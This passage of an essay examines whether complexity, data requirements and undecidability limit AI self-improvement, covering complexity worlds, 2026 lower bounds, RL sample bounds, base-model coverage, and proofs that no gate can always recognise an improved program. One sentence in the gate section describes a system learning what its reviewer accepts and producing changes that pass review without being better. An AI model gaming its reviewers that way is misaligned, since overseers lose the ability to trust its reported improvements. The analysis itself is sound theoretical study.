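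Children learn much of this behaviour within a few years, so it can't be hard for every learner. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children start with biases that evolution found through an immense search, but their theorem doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right biases. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that producing human-level AI through learning is intractable, and doesn't claim to have proved it possible.

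### From hard problems to weak machines

Even if machines can learn human skills, complexity might keep them from going much further. Gwern reconstructs this argument from writers such as Ramez Naam and finds it valid, but disputes its premises:

| Premise | Gwern's reply |
|---|---|
| Most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse | The proofs concern exact answers in the worst case; approximations, special cases and typical instances are often much easier |
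| Programs can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent manages only slightly larger ones | Better code, special hardware and more machines can multiply the size an agent can handle |
| Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward | In competition, a tiny advantage can win everything |
| Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run | Small advantages build up |
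| If each AI has small effects, all of them together do too | People can copy software onto as many machines as they have |

Gwern uses chess to illustrate how advantages build up. Based on their ratings, a leading 2016 program would be expected to score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

Gwern holds that any one of these objections is enough to defeat the argument, but the objection about faster machines and code is weak if a problem takes exponential time. In the traveling salesman problem, a thousandfold speedup would then allow only ten more cities. Gwern's case therefore depends mostly on the first objection, that typical instances are easier.

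Naam also applies the argument to self-improvement. If designing intelligence gets harder with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself with almost no resources and no loss of intelligence.

A different reading of the square law doesn't produce a ceiling either. Suppose reaching level *I* takes *I*² units of research in total, and a system at level *I* does *I* units a year. Then

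d(*I*²)/d*t* = *I*, so d*I*/d*t* = ½

and the system gains half a level every year indefinitely. With a cube in place of the square, progress keeps slowing but still has no upper limit. Gwern makes the related point that steeply rising costs stop progress only for a system whose supply of computation is fixed.

### Problems that are hard on average

The best objection to Gwern's first reply is that some problems are hard in typical cases too, and cryptography depends on them. A laptop can multiply two random 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets ordinary computers recover the primes from the product in a feasible time. A bank's software picks its primes at random, so its encryption would not be secure if only rare products were hard to factor.

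P ≠ NP is necessary for this kind of security but not sufficient, as Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, stresses. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds in 1995, any of which could be ours as far as anyone has proved:

| World | Which problems are hard |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | None in NP; fast programs solve them all |
| Heuristica | Some instances, but they are hard to find, and typical ones are easy |
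| Pessiland | Typical instances, but nobody can generate hard ones together with their solutions, so there is no cryptography |
| Minicrypt | Typical instances, in a form that allows secret-key encryption but not public-key encryption |
| Cryptomania | Typical instances, in a form that allows both |

In Heuristica, Gwern's reply would be right about every problem in NP. Most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania because nobody has broken the best systems. That evidence may soon change. Aaronson reported on 27 November 2026 that AI laboratories would soon release a major theoretical advance in codebreaking that poses no imminent danger to systems in use. He also thought it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians.

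Hardness on average restores Naam's argument only if the tasks that matter resemble ciphers. People design ciphers to have no pattern that helps anyone without the key, whereas road networks and computer programs are full of patterns. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. Even codebreakers can often avoid the hard problem. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without solving it, including stolen keys and hardware bugs planted in computers on their way to customers.

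### Rules that no fast learner can discover

Cryptographic hardness sets a firm limit on learning if the ciphers are secure. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. A pseudorandom function is a short, fast program with a secret key, and its outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key.

A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key can answer each input with a single bit. Even if a learner chooses the inputs and studies as many examples as it has time for, it can't predict the answer to a new input noticeably better than chance.

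The examples contain enough information to identify the key. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, and each wrong one matches all 200 answers with probability about 1 in 2²⁰⁰, so the chance that any wrong key fits is about 1 in 2⁷². A learner with unlimited time could try every key and keep the one that fits. The obstacle is computation, as it was for the pseudorandom strings that Finzi and colleagues studied.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that this kind of difficulty extends to rules that look much simpler. A method that could efficiently learn every small logical formula, or every finite-state machine, from random examples would break standard cryptography. So if the cryptography is secure, no amount of self-improvement can produce a fast learner that discovers every short rule from its outputs. The theorem does not establish how many of the rules in nature or in human work are of the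 hard kind. It also assumes that the learner has only the examples. A learner given the 128-bit key can predict every later answer.

### Testing a supposed floor

Most of these limits rest on beliefs about the fastest possible algorithm, and in late 2026 several such beliefs turned out to be wrong. For about 60 years, the benchmark for the Fourier transform was *n* log *n* operations. OpenAI's October method replaces log *n* with log *n* raised to a power slightly below 1, which Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* gives as roughly 0.9999999999999. The method saves less than one operation on a million samples, but it proved that *n* log *n* was not the minimum.

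OpenAI's November result for linear circuits consists of an algorithm and a lower bound, both about *n* times the square root of log *n*. Maier notes that the two match up to a factor of log *n* raised to an arbitrarily small power.

A program can sometimes get below a proved minimum by taking steps the proof doesn't cover. Any method that sorts a million items only by comparing pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs and write out the sorted list, which takes about a million steps to read the marks and another million to write them.

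The exponential-time hypothesis was a more influential belief. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose exponent grows only about as fast as *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*).

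The refutation changes little in practice. Older algorithms already guaranteed an answer in about 2^(0.39*n*) steps. If the hidden constant in the new exponent were 1, the new algorithm would be faster only for formulas with more than 2⁵⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers people use now. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a formula with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds.

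The 2ⁿ running time for the travelling salesman problem is also unaffected, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Many published lower bounds on running time assumed the exponential-time hypothesis. Fortnow points out that those bounds may still be correct, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

Experts have also been too optimistic, for example in hoping to multiply matrices with an exponent of 2. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch reports that OpenAI proved in November that an arithmetic circuit needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. No such bound has yet been proved for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits.

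### What VP ≠ VNP rules out

The determinant and the permanent of an *n* × *n* table of numbers use the same products, each with one number from every row and column. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. If an entry is 1 when a worker can do a job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. A computer can find the determinant in about *n*³ steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ.

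Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that this gap is real for algebraic circuits, which start from the entries and constants and can only add, multiply and reuse earlier results. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two bounds. Anthropic's is the stronger, and requires a circuit of size at least

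2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c* > 0. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, but slowly. With *c* = 1, it overtakes *n*³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows. The gap between this bound and 2ⁿ is enormous, so much faster methods than today's may exist even within the model.

The proofs rule out any polynomial-size algebraic circuit for the permanent, and any way to rewrite the permanent as the determinant of a matrix only polynomially larger. They don't rule out a fast program that works on the individual bits of the numbers. Fortnow warns in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the result gives no technique for proving P ≠ NP.

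Smaller changes to the question can also make it easier to answer. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant. A program can therefore quickly find whether the number of ways to assign the workers is odd or even. A fast randomised method, known since 2001, can estimate the permanent to any chosen accuracy when no entry is negative.

### Proofs, conjectures and missing algorithms

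| Claim | Status in December 2026 | Which programs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Fourier transform takes about *n*√(log *n*) operations | Proved | Linear circuits |
| Multiplying matrices takes at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions | Proved | Arithmetic circuits |
| The permanent takes more than polynomially many operations | Proved | Algebraic circuits |
| Perfect play at chess takes exponential time as the board grows | Proved in 1981 | All programs |
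| NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time programs | Conjectured | All programs |
| Standard ciphers are hard to break in typical cases | Conjectured | All programs |
| 3-SAT takes 2^(*cn*) steps | Conjectured in 1999, refuted in 2026 | All programs |
| The travelling salesman problem takes about 2ⁿ steps | Nobody knows a better guaranteed method | No lower bound this high |

Confidence in the conjectures can change with the evidence. Aaronson lowered his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The last row of the table is the weakest kind of evidence, since it shows only that people and machines have looked for something better and not found it.

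Chess has the strongest kind of bound in the table, a proof that covers every program, but the proof applies to a generalised game on boards of unlimited size. Programs that play imperfectly have been beating world champions on the ordinary board since 1997.

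## How much experience learning requires

A chess program can learn from the rules alone, but a learner that faces an unfamiliar machine or disease has to observe it. No learner can be reliable with fewer than a certain number of observations, however much computing it has. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy and confidence.

### Telling two coins apart

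Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. A learner flips it *n* times and has to say which it is, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the fair coin produces a particular sequence *x* of flips, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the biased coin does. The learner may use any rule at all, but for each sequence the rule must answer either "biased", which is wrong if the coin is fair, or "fair", which is wrong if it is biased. Each sequence therefore adds at least the smaller of *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) to the sum of the two error rates, α and β:

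α + β ≥ Σ min(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)) ≥ ½ (Σ √(*P*(*x*)*Q*(*x*)))² ≥ ½ e^(−*nD*)

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the last is Jensen's inequality. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between single flips of the two coins, here with natural logarithms:

*D* = ½ ln(0.5/0.51) + ½ ln(0.5/0.49) ≈ 0.0002

If both error rates are at most 5%, their sum is at most 0.1. Then e^(*nD*) must be at least 5, so *n* is at least (ln 5)/*D*, or about 8,000 flips.

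The true requirement is higher. The best test with a fixed number of flips needs about 27,000, and one that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs about 13,000 on average. After only 2,000 flips, the best possible test is still wrong about a third of the time.

The derivation doesn't involve running time, so more computing can't lower the minimum. The minimum depends heavily on the size of the difference, because *D* shrinks with the square of that difference. If the biased coin landed heads 50.1% of the time, the minimum would be about 800,000 flips.

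### Learning rules and choosing actions

In the PAC framework ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives random examples with correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. It knows that the true rule belongs to some class. The class has a VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. In the worst case the learner needs on the order of

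(*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples. If even the best rule in the class makes mistakes, ε² replaces ε.

For example, suppose 96% of a clinic's patients have one common illness, while the other 4% are spread evenly over 1,000 rare ones. Each illness responds to only one of two drugs, and no pattern shows which. Among 12,500 patients, about 500 have a rare illness, so at least half of the rare illnesses are new to the learner. It can only guess the drug for those, so its average error rate is at least 1%. A learner that could choose which illnesses to study would need only about 500 cases of rare illnesses to do as well. If one drug worked for every viral illness and the other for every bacterial one, *d* would be tiny and a few examples might be enough. The no-free-lunch theorems describe the opposite extreme, where no pattern connects any of the inputs.

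Often the learner has to act while it learns. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, it chooses one of *K* options in each of *T* rounds and sees only that option's payout. Its regret is the reward it loses while learning, compared with having followed the best policy from the start. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that if a method's regret grows more slowly than any power of *T* on every problem in a class, its regret is eventually at least about

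(Σ Δₐ/*D*ₐ) ln *T*

The sum covers every option *a* that isn't the best. Δₐ is how much less the option pays on average than the best one, and *D*ₐ is the divergence of its payouts from the best option's. If two machines pay out one coin with probabilities of 50% and 51%, the formula gives 50 ln *T*. In the long run, each tenfold increase in *T* requires about 11,500 more tries of the worse machine and costs about 115 coins.

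Lai and Robbins kept the payouts fixed as *T* grew. If *T* is fixed first, the payouts can be set too close together for the learner to tell apart in *T* rounds, but far enough apart for its mistakes to add up. With a gap of about √(*K*/*T*), every method has regret of at least a constant times √(*KT*) on some problem. The worst-case average loss per round therefore falls no faster than 1/√*T*, and halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

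Reinforcement learning adds states that depend on earlier actions. Suppose there are *S* states, *A* actions in each and *H* steps per episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. To find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best, a learner needs on the order of *SAH*²/ε² episodes in the worst case. The learner chooses its actions, but it can test them in a state only after reaching that state. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ε set to 1% of the maximum total reward, the formula gives 100 million episodes, up to a constant factor. This "tabular" bound assumes that experience in one state is no guide to any other.

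### A lock with ten billion codes

A lock opens only after ten correct digits and gives no feedback before then. There are 10¹⁰ equally likely codes and each failed attempt rules out just one, so every learner needs about 5 billion attempts on average. The tabular bound allows for this because the learner's state is the digits entered so far, and there are 1.1 billion such states.

If the lock clicks after each correct digit until the first wrong one, the learner can find the code one digit at a time, in 46 attempts on average and at most 91. If the lock clicks only when the first five digits are all correct, the learner needs about 100,000 attempts.

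Prior knowledge can help just as much. A learner that knows the code is one of 1,000 phone numbers needs about 500 attempts even if the lock is silent. The code contains only 33 bits, so 34 answers would be enough if the learner could ask any yes-or-no question. But the silent lock can only accept or reject a complete code, and it nearly always rejects.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning from rewards for outcomes can require exponentially more experience than learning from rewards for individual steps. It also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone in problems with good coverability, which roughly means that one body of experience could cover the situations any policy would reach.

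*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies the cases in between. It divides an episode into *m* segments, and after each one the learner gets a random yes or no. A higher total reward in the segment makes yes more likely. In a long segment, the total can be so high that the answer is almost always yes, even when the learner could have done better. The upper bound on regret contains the factor exp(*Hr*/2*m*), where *H* is the number of steps in an episode and *r* is the maximum reward per step, and a lower bound shows that no method can avoid an exponential factor. If *Hr* is 20, the factor falls from about 22,000 with one segment to about 7 with five. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the exponential dependence remains even if the learner can generalise between states through a linear model.

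### Mistakes that can't be undone

The lock lets the learner try again after every failure. Suppose instead that a machine has two unmarked buttons. One makes it pay a coin every second from then on, and the other destroys it. A learner that presses a button has a 50% chance of destroying the machine, and one that never presses earns nothing. On average, either learner loses at least half of what it could have earned, and that share doesn't shrink with time.

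A learner that must try every action is in greater danger. If each of 1,000 untested actions has an independent 1% chance of being fatal, a learner that tries them all has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved in 2020 that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated, given an assumption about its actual environment. They proposed an agent that leaves the exploring to a mentor.

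Guarantees of successful learning usually assume that the learner can recover from any action. If it can't recover from some actions, it needs an outside warning about them, such as a label on a button or the wreck of another machine of the same type.

### What the base model can already sample

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 tokens, and a reward for the final result alone gives no feedback on partial progress. Reinforcement learning is feasible only because the base model, the model before this training, already gives some good answers a reasonable probability.

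Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

*C* = max π\*(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)

Here π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the base model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π\* is the best model under an objective that rewards good answers and penalises distance from the base model. The maximum is over all prompts and answers. If π\* nearly always writes a certain proof and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, *C* is about a million.

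Foster and colleagues study algorithms that can reach answers only by sampling them from a model. They construct problems in which a single hidden answer earns a high reward. The algorithm can either draw about *C* answers from the base model or search blindly for the right parameters, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters. If the penalty for leaving the base model is weak and there are enough parameters, the algorithm needs at least on the order of *C* samples, unless it has a sizeable share of all possible answers scored.

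This is a minimum on computation, unlike the minimum for the coins. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that can draw a million answers and send only a few to be scored, choosing those that differ most from the ones already scored. The number of scores it needs doesn't depend on *C*, while a standard method that has every sample scored also needs on the order of *C* scores. The theory assumes that training adjusts only a linear function of fixed features, as when developers retrain just the last layer of a network.

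Under a further assumption, if a learner explores step by step, the experience it needs depends on the base model's coverage of single tokens rather than whole answers. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right one time in ten, it produces the whole solution on average once in 10 billion attempts. A learner that can explore each step separately soon finds the right one, much as a combination lock is quick to open if it clicks at each correct digit.

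*The Coverage Principle* (2025) explains that next-token prediction tends to improve a base model's coverage, although the model's average prediction loss can be a poor guide to how much coverage it has.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers estimate coverage with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it solves 60 of them 80% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 48%, but its pass@*k* can't exceed 60%. The base model's pass@*k* exceeds 60% at 46 attempts and reaches 99% at 256.

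*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

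Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@*k* also counts lucky guesses. When they required both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every *k* up to 1,024. This result depends on another language model's judgement of the reasoning. Luck also can't explain everything in the original study. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24.

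A larger comparison supports the sceptics. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Much of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up on resampling or reading. The starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, so they may have had less left to discover.

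Controlled experiments show more clearly when new abilities appear. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that models that had learned two functions separately could learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. But in *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new strategies. They taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the versions taught only one method levelled off at 50–60%, while those taught both learned when to use each and exceeded 95%.

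In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested three small models that had learned two simple operations on strings of digits almost perfectly. None of them solved any test problem that combined the two operations, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the models. The third improved to 48%, but Qu found that it could occasionally solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems before this training. One of the two that had not improved reached 45% when it saw 100 worked examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning.

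A few early successes can lead a model to solve much harder problems. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, then gave it problems too long to finish that way. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model had learned to combine several steps into one and could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

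The training set also contained problems short enough to solve one step at a time, which provided rewards from the start. Learning from these problems can help the model solve longer ones. If practice on short problems raises the success rate of each step from 10% to 50%, the chance of completing a ten-step solution rises from one in 10 billion to about one in 1,000. The base model's coverage limits what the first rounds of training can reward, but later rounds start from a better model.

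Teachers can also supply the early successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) gave models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of their ability, then trained them with reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

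The evidence for models that use tools is weaker. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training expanded what an agent could solve on questions where each search depends on the last. Within 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and its base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model didn't, and the base model solved one that the trained agent didn't. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16, but this doesn't show what the base model could do in several hundred.

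Two further results show how much depends on pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to partly pretrained models. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level mathematics, and models with a higher pass@*k* before this training generally had a higher one after it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the advantage of trained models on factual questions narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The training mainly made rarely recalled facts easier to retrieve and added few new ones.

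### Fewer observations or less waiting

If experience with other coins showed that biased ones land heads 60% of the time, the divergence *D* would be about 0.02, and the minimum would fall from 8,000 flips to 79. Pretraining and transfer from related tasks help in this way, by ruling out possibilities the learner would otherwise have to test. A more precise instrument also helps, because each observation carries more information.

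Yang and colleagues describe how models can gather experience by running code, calling tools and acting in simulators. A simulator can produce a billion coin flips in seconds, but those flips carry no information about a real coin whose bias nobody knows. Simulation can still replace most real trials when engineers know the physics well, and they then need to measure only the uncertain parts.

Running experiments in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of observations needed. With ten copies of the clicking lock, a learner could try all ten values for a digit at once and find the combination in ten rounds. With ten copies of the silent lock, the learner would still need about 500 million rounds.

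| Source of help | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and transfer | The possibilities left to distinguish | Observations of whatever is new about the case |
| Better instruments | The information in each observation | Smaller differences still take more observations |
| Simulation | The number of trials in the real world | Measurements to check the simulator |
| Parallel experiments | The elapsed time | The number of observations, and the time each one takes |

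### A five-year trial

Suppose 10% of patients on a standard treatment relapse within five years, and a new drug would lower this to 8%. Researchers want to distinguish that effect from no effect, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If they were certain of the 10% figure, they could give everyone the drug, and the best test would need about 2,200 patients. But relapse rates vary between places and periods, so the researchers need a comparison group on the standard treatment, which raises the total to about 8,850.

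If one hospital enrols 500 patients a year, enrolment takes almost 18 years. Twenty such hospitals could finish in 11 months, but the last patient's five-year result would still take another five years.

A more intelligent system could help before the trial begins. If it designed a drug that lowered relapses to 4%, about 770 patients would be enough. It might also find a blood test at three months that predicts relapse, though researchers would have to confirm that drugs that improve the test result also prevent relapses. Such substitute measures can mislead. In 1989 a large American trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths.

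A laboratory that trained a better model every month would produce 60 models in the five years after a drug trial enrolled its last patient. Each model could reanalyse the trial's results so far and plan better trials for other drugs, but none could use data on relapses that had not happened yet.

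## Why no program can always tell whether a change is an improvement

No program can always tell from the complete code whether a new version of a piece of software is better than the old one, even though the code and the input together determine everything the software will do.

The simplest question of this kind is whether a program ever stops, known as the halting problem. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. For example, a program could search for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and stop only if it finds one. Nobody could tell whether that program would stop until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge's Lean-checked proof of the hypothesis showed that it never will. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single program answers it correctly for every input.

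Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no program can always tell whether a program has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program outputs 1 on the input 0. For any program *P*, we could write a second program that runs *P* and then outputs 1. The second program outputs 1 exactly when *P* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Rice's theorem applies only to what programs do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a question about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, is decidable.

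### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Moser and colleagues apply this reasoning to gates. In their example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. The old program *p* outputs 0, so it scores 0. The gate receives the code of *p* and of a candidate *q*, and always reaches a verdict. When somebody runs the candidate, it does the following:

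1. It runs the gate on *p* and *q*.
2. If the gate accepts *q*, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects *q*, it outputs 1.

The first step requires *q* to have its own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The simplest examples are quines, which print their own source code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the same technique to construct programs that simulate themselves.

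If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and scores no better than *p*, so the gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and scores better than *p*, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Every gate is therefore wrong about the candidate built around it.

The mistake is easy to see afterwards, because *q* stops soon after the gate does. A second gate could run the first one and evaluate *q* correctly, but it would fail on a different candidate. A gate also can't avoid the mistake by running *q* to the end, because *q* would start the gate, which would start *q* again, and the gate would never return an answer.

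A similar construction proves Turing's theorem. For any program that supposedly solves the halting problem, we can write a second program that runs forever if the first outputs "stops" for it, and stops if the first outputs "runs forever".

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as its average reward on a benchmark, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof also builds the candidate that defeats the gate. They compare it to a real problem, in which a system that learns from past verdicts what its reviewer accepts can produce changes that pass review without being better.

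### Finding just one improvement

A laboratory may not need to judge every candidate, since one improvement is enough to make progress. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher, which receives the old program and the code of a generator that lists candidates. If the list contains an improvement, the searcher must return one. If it doesn't, the searcher may report that it found nothing, but it must not return a candidate.

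This task is also impossible in general. Suppose the list is *q* followed by endless copies of the old program. This time *q* runs the searcher on the list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks *q* and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks *q*, it has returned a candidate no better than the old program. If it doesn't, *q* is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has either missed it or returned a copy of the old program.

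Random choices don't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong about any given pair of programs with a probability of at most one third. If it flips ten coins, an ordinary program can try all 1,024 possible sequences and accept whenever at least half of them lead the gate to accept. That program would be a gate that is never wrong, which the first theorem rules out. The number of flips may vary, but if the gate stops on every sequence of flips, the number of cases to try is finite.

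Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to build the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists. A gate that stores earlier cases has the same weakness, because in each state of its memory it is an ordinary gate with its own bad candidate. The theorem covers only programs, so it doesn't apply to a gate that relies on a person's judgment, but that doesn't show that the person would judge better.

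### Why more data does not help

The gate's task is difficult because it must be right about every possible program, however long that program takes to produce its output. The gate has the complete code of both programs, so it isn't missing any fact about the world, as a program is with the coin under the cup.

Giving the gate a database of every experiment ever done would still not let it judge every candidate correctly, because the gate and the database together are just a larger program, and some candidate contains a copy of both. More generally, Lu (2026) proves in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that adding a fixed finite file never makes an undecidable question decidable. The construction of *q* also works if the gate can query a live data source, provided the candidates can query the same source.

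An observer who sees a candidate output 1 knows its score. But if the candidate has produced nothing after a million steps, it may still output 1 later, and no number of further steps without output rules this out.

### What a gate can still guarantee

The theorem rules out a gate that always gives an answer, never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and never rejects one that is. Any two of these properties are possible together, at least when the old program is known to output 0. A gate that always gives an answer can avoid rejecting improvements by accepting every change, or avoid accepting changes that aren't improvements by rejecting every change. A gate that runs each candidate and accepts it once the candidate outputs 1 avoids both errors, but the gate runs forever on some candidates.

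A gate that may revise its verdicts can also end up right about every candidate. It runs both programs side by side and, at each moment, counts the candidate as better if the candidate has output 1 and the old program hasn't. The verdict changes at most twice and eventually becomes correct. Lu proves that for procedures like this, no program can always tell when the latest verdict is final, so the laboratory wouldn't know when it could safely install the candidate.

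Giving up some improvements is more practical. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, can replace *x* × 2 with *x* + *x* wherever the two always give the same result and addition is faster. It can apply many such rules without deciding whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, but it misses every improvement that its rules don't cover.

If a family of programs is restricted enough, a finite number of tests can even establish that a program in it is right on infinitely many inputs. In Lu's example, a teacher labels whole numbers 0 or 1. The learner knows that the teacher adds some of each number's last three binary digits and labels it 1 if the sum is odd. There are eight such rules, depending on which digits the teacher adds.

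If the teacher labels 3, 5 and 6 as 0, 1 and 1, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the number 1. If the teacher labels 1, 2 and 4 instead, only one rule fits, so the learner can label every whole number without the teacher.

The learner can rely on three labels only because it knows beforehand what kind of rule the teacher uses. Lu proves that no program can find a decisive set of tests for every finite family of programs, even if each family has only two members. One member might always output 0, while the other outputs 1 on the number *t* if some chosen program has stopped within *t* steps, and 0 otherwise. Finding an input that separates them, or establishing that none exists, would require solving the halting problem.

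### Accepting only proved improvements

The best-known design that gives up some improvements is the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Schmidhuber (2003) proposed it in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with an ordinary method for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards and the resources its operations use, and whatever its designers know about the environment.

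The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now leads to a higher expected reward than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching and may find something better later, so the proof has to show that the rewrite is worth more than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

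This guarantee depends on accurate axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. The machine also can't make improvements that are unprovable from its axioms, or that it can't prove in the time and memory available. Schmidhuber plays down these restrictions on the grounds that people can't do much without a proof either. But people often adopt changes based on measurements rather than proof, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel.

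Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list everything that follows from a set of axioms, but no program can list exactly the pairs in which the candidate beats the old program. If the gate missed only finitely many of these pairs, a program could add them to the gate's list and make it complete, which is impossible.

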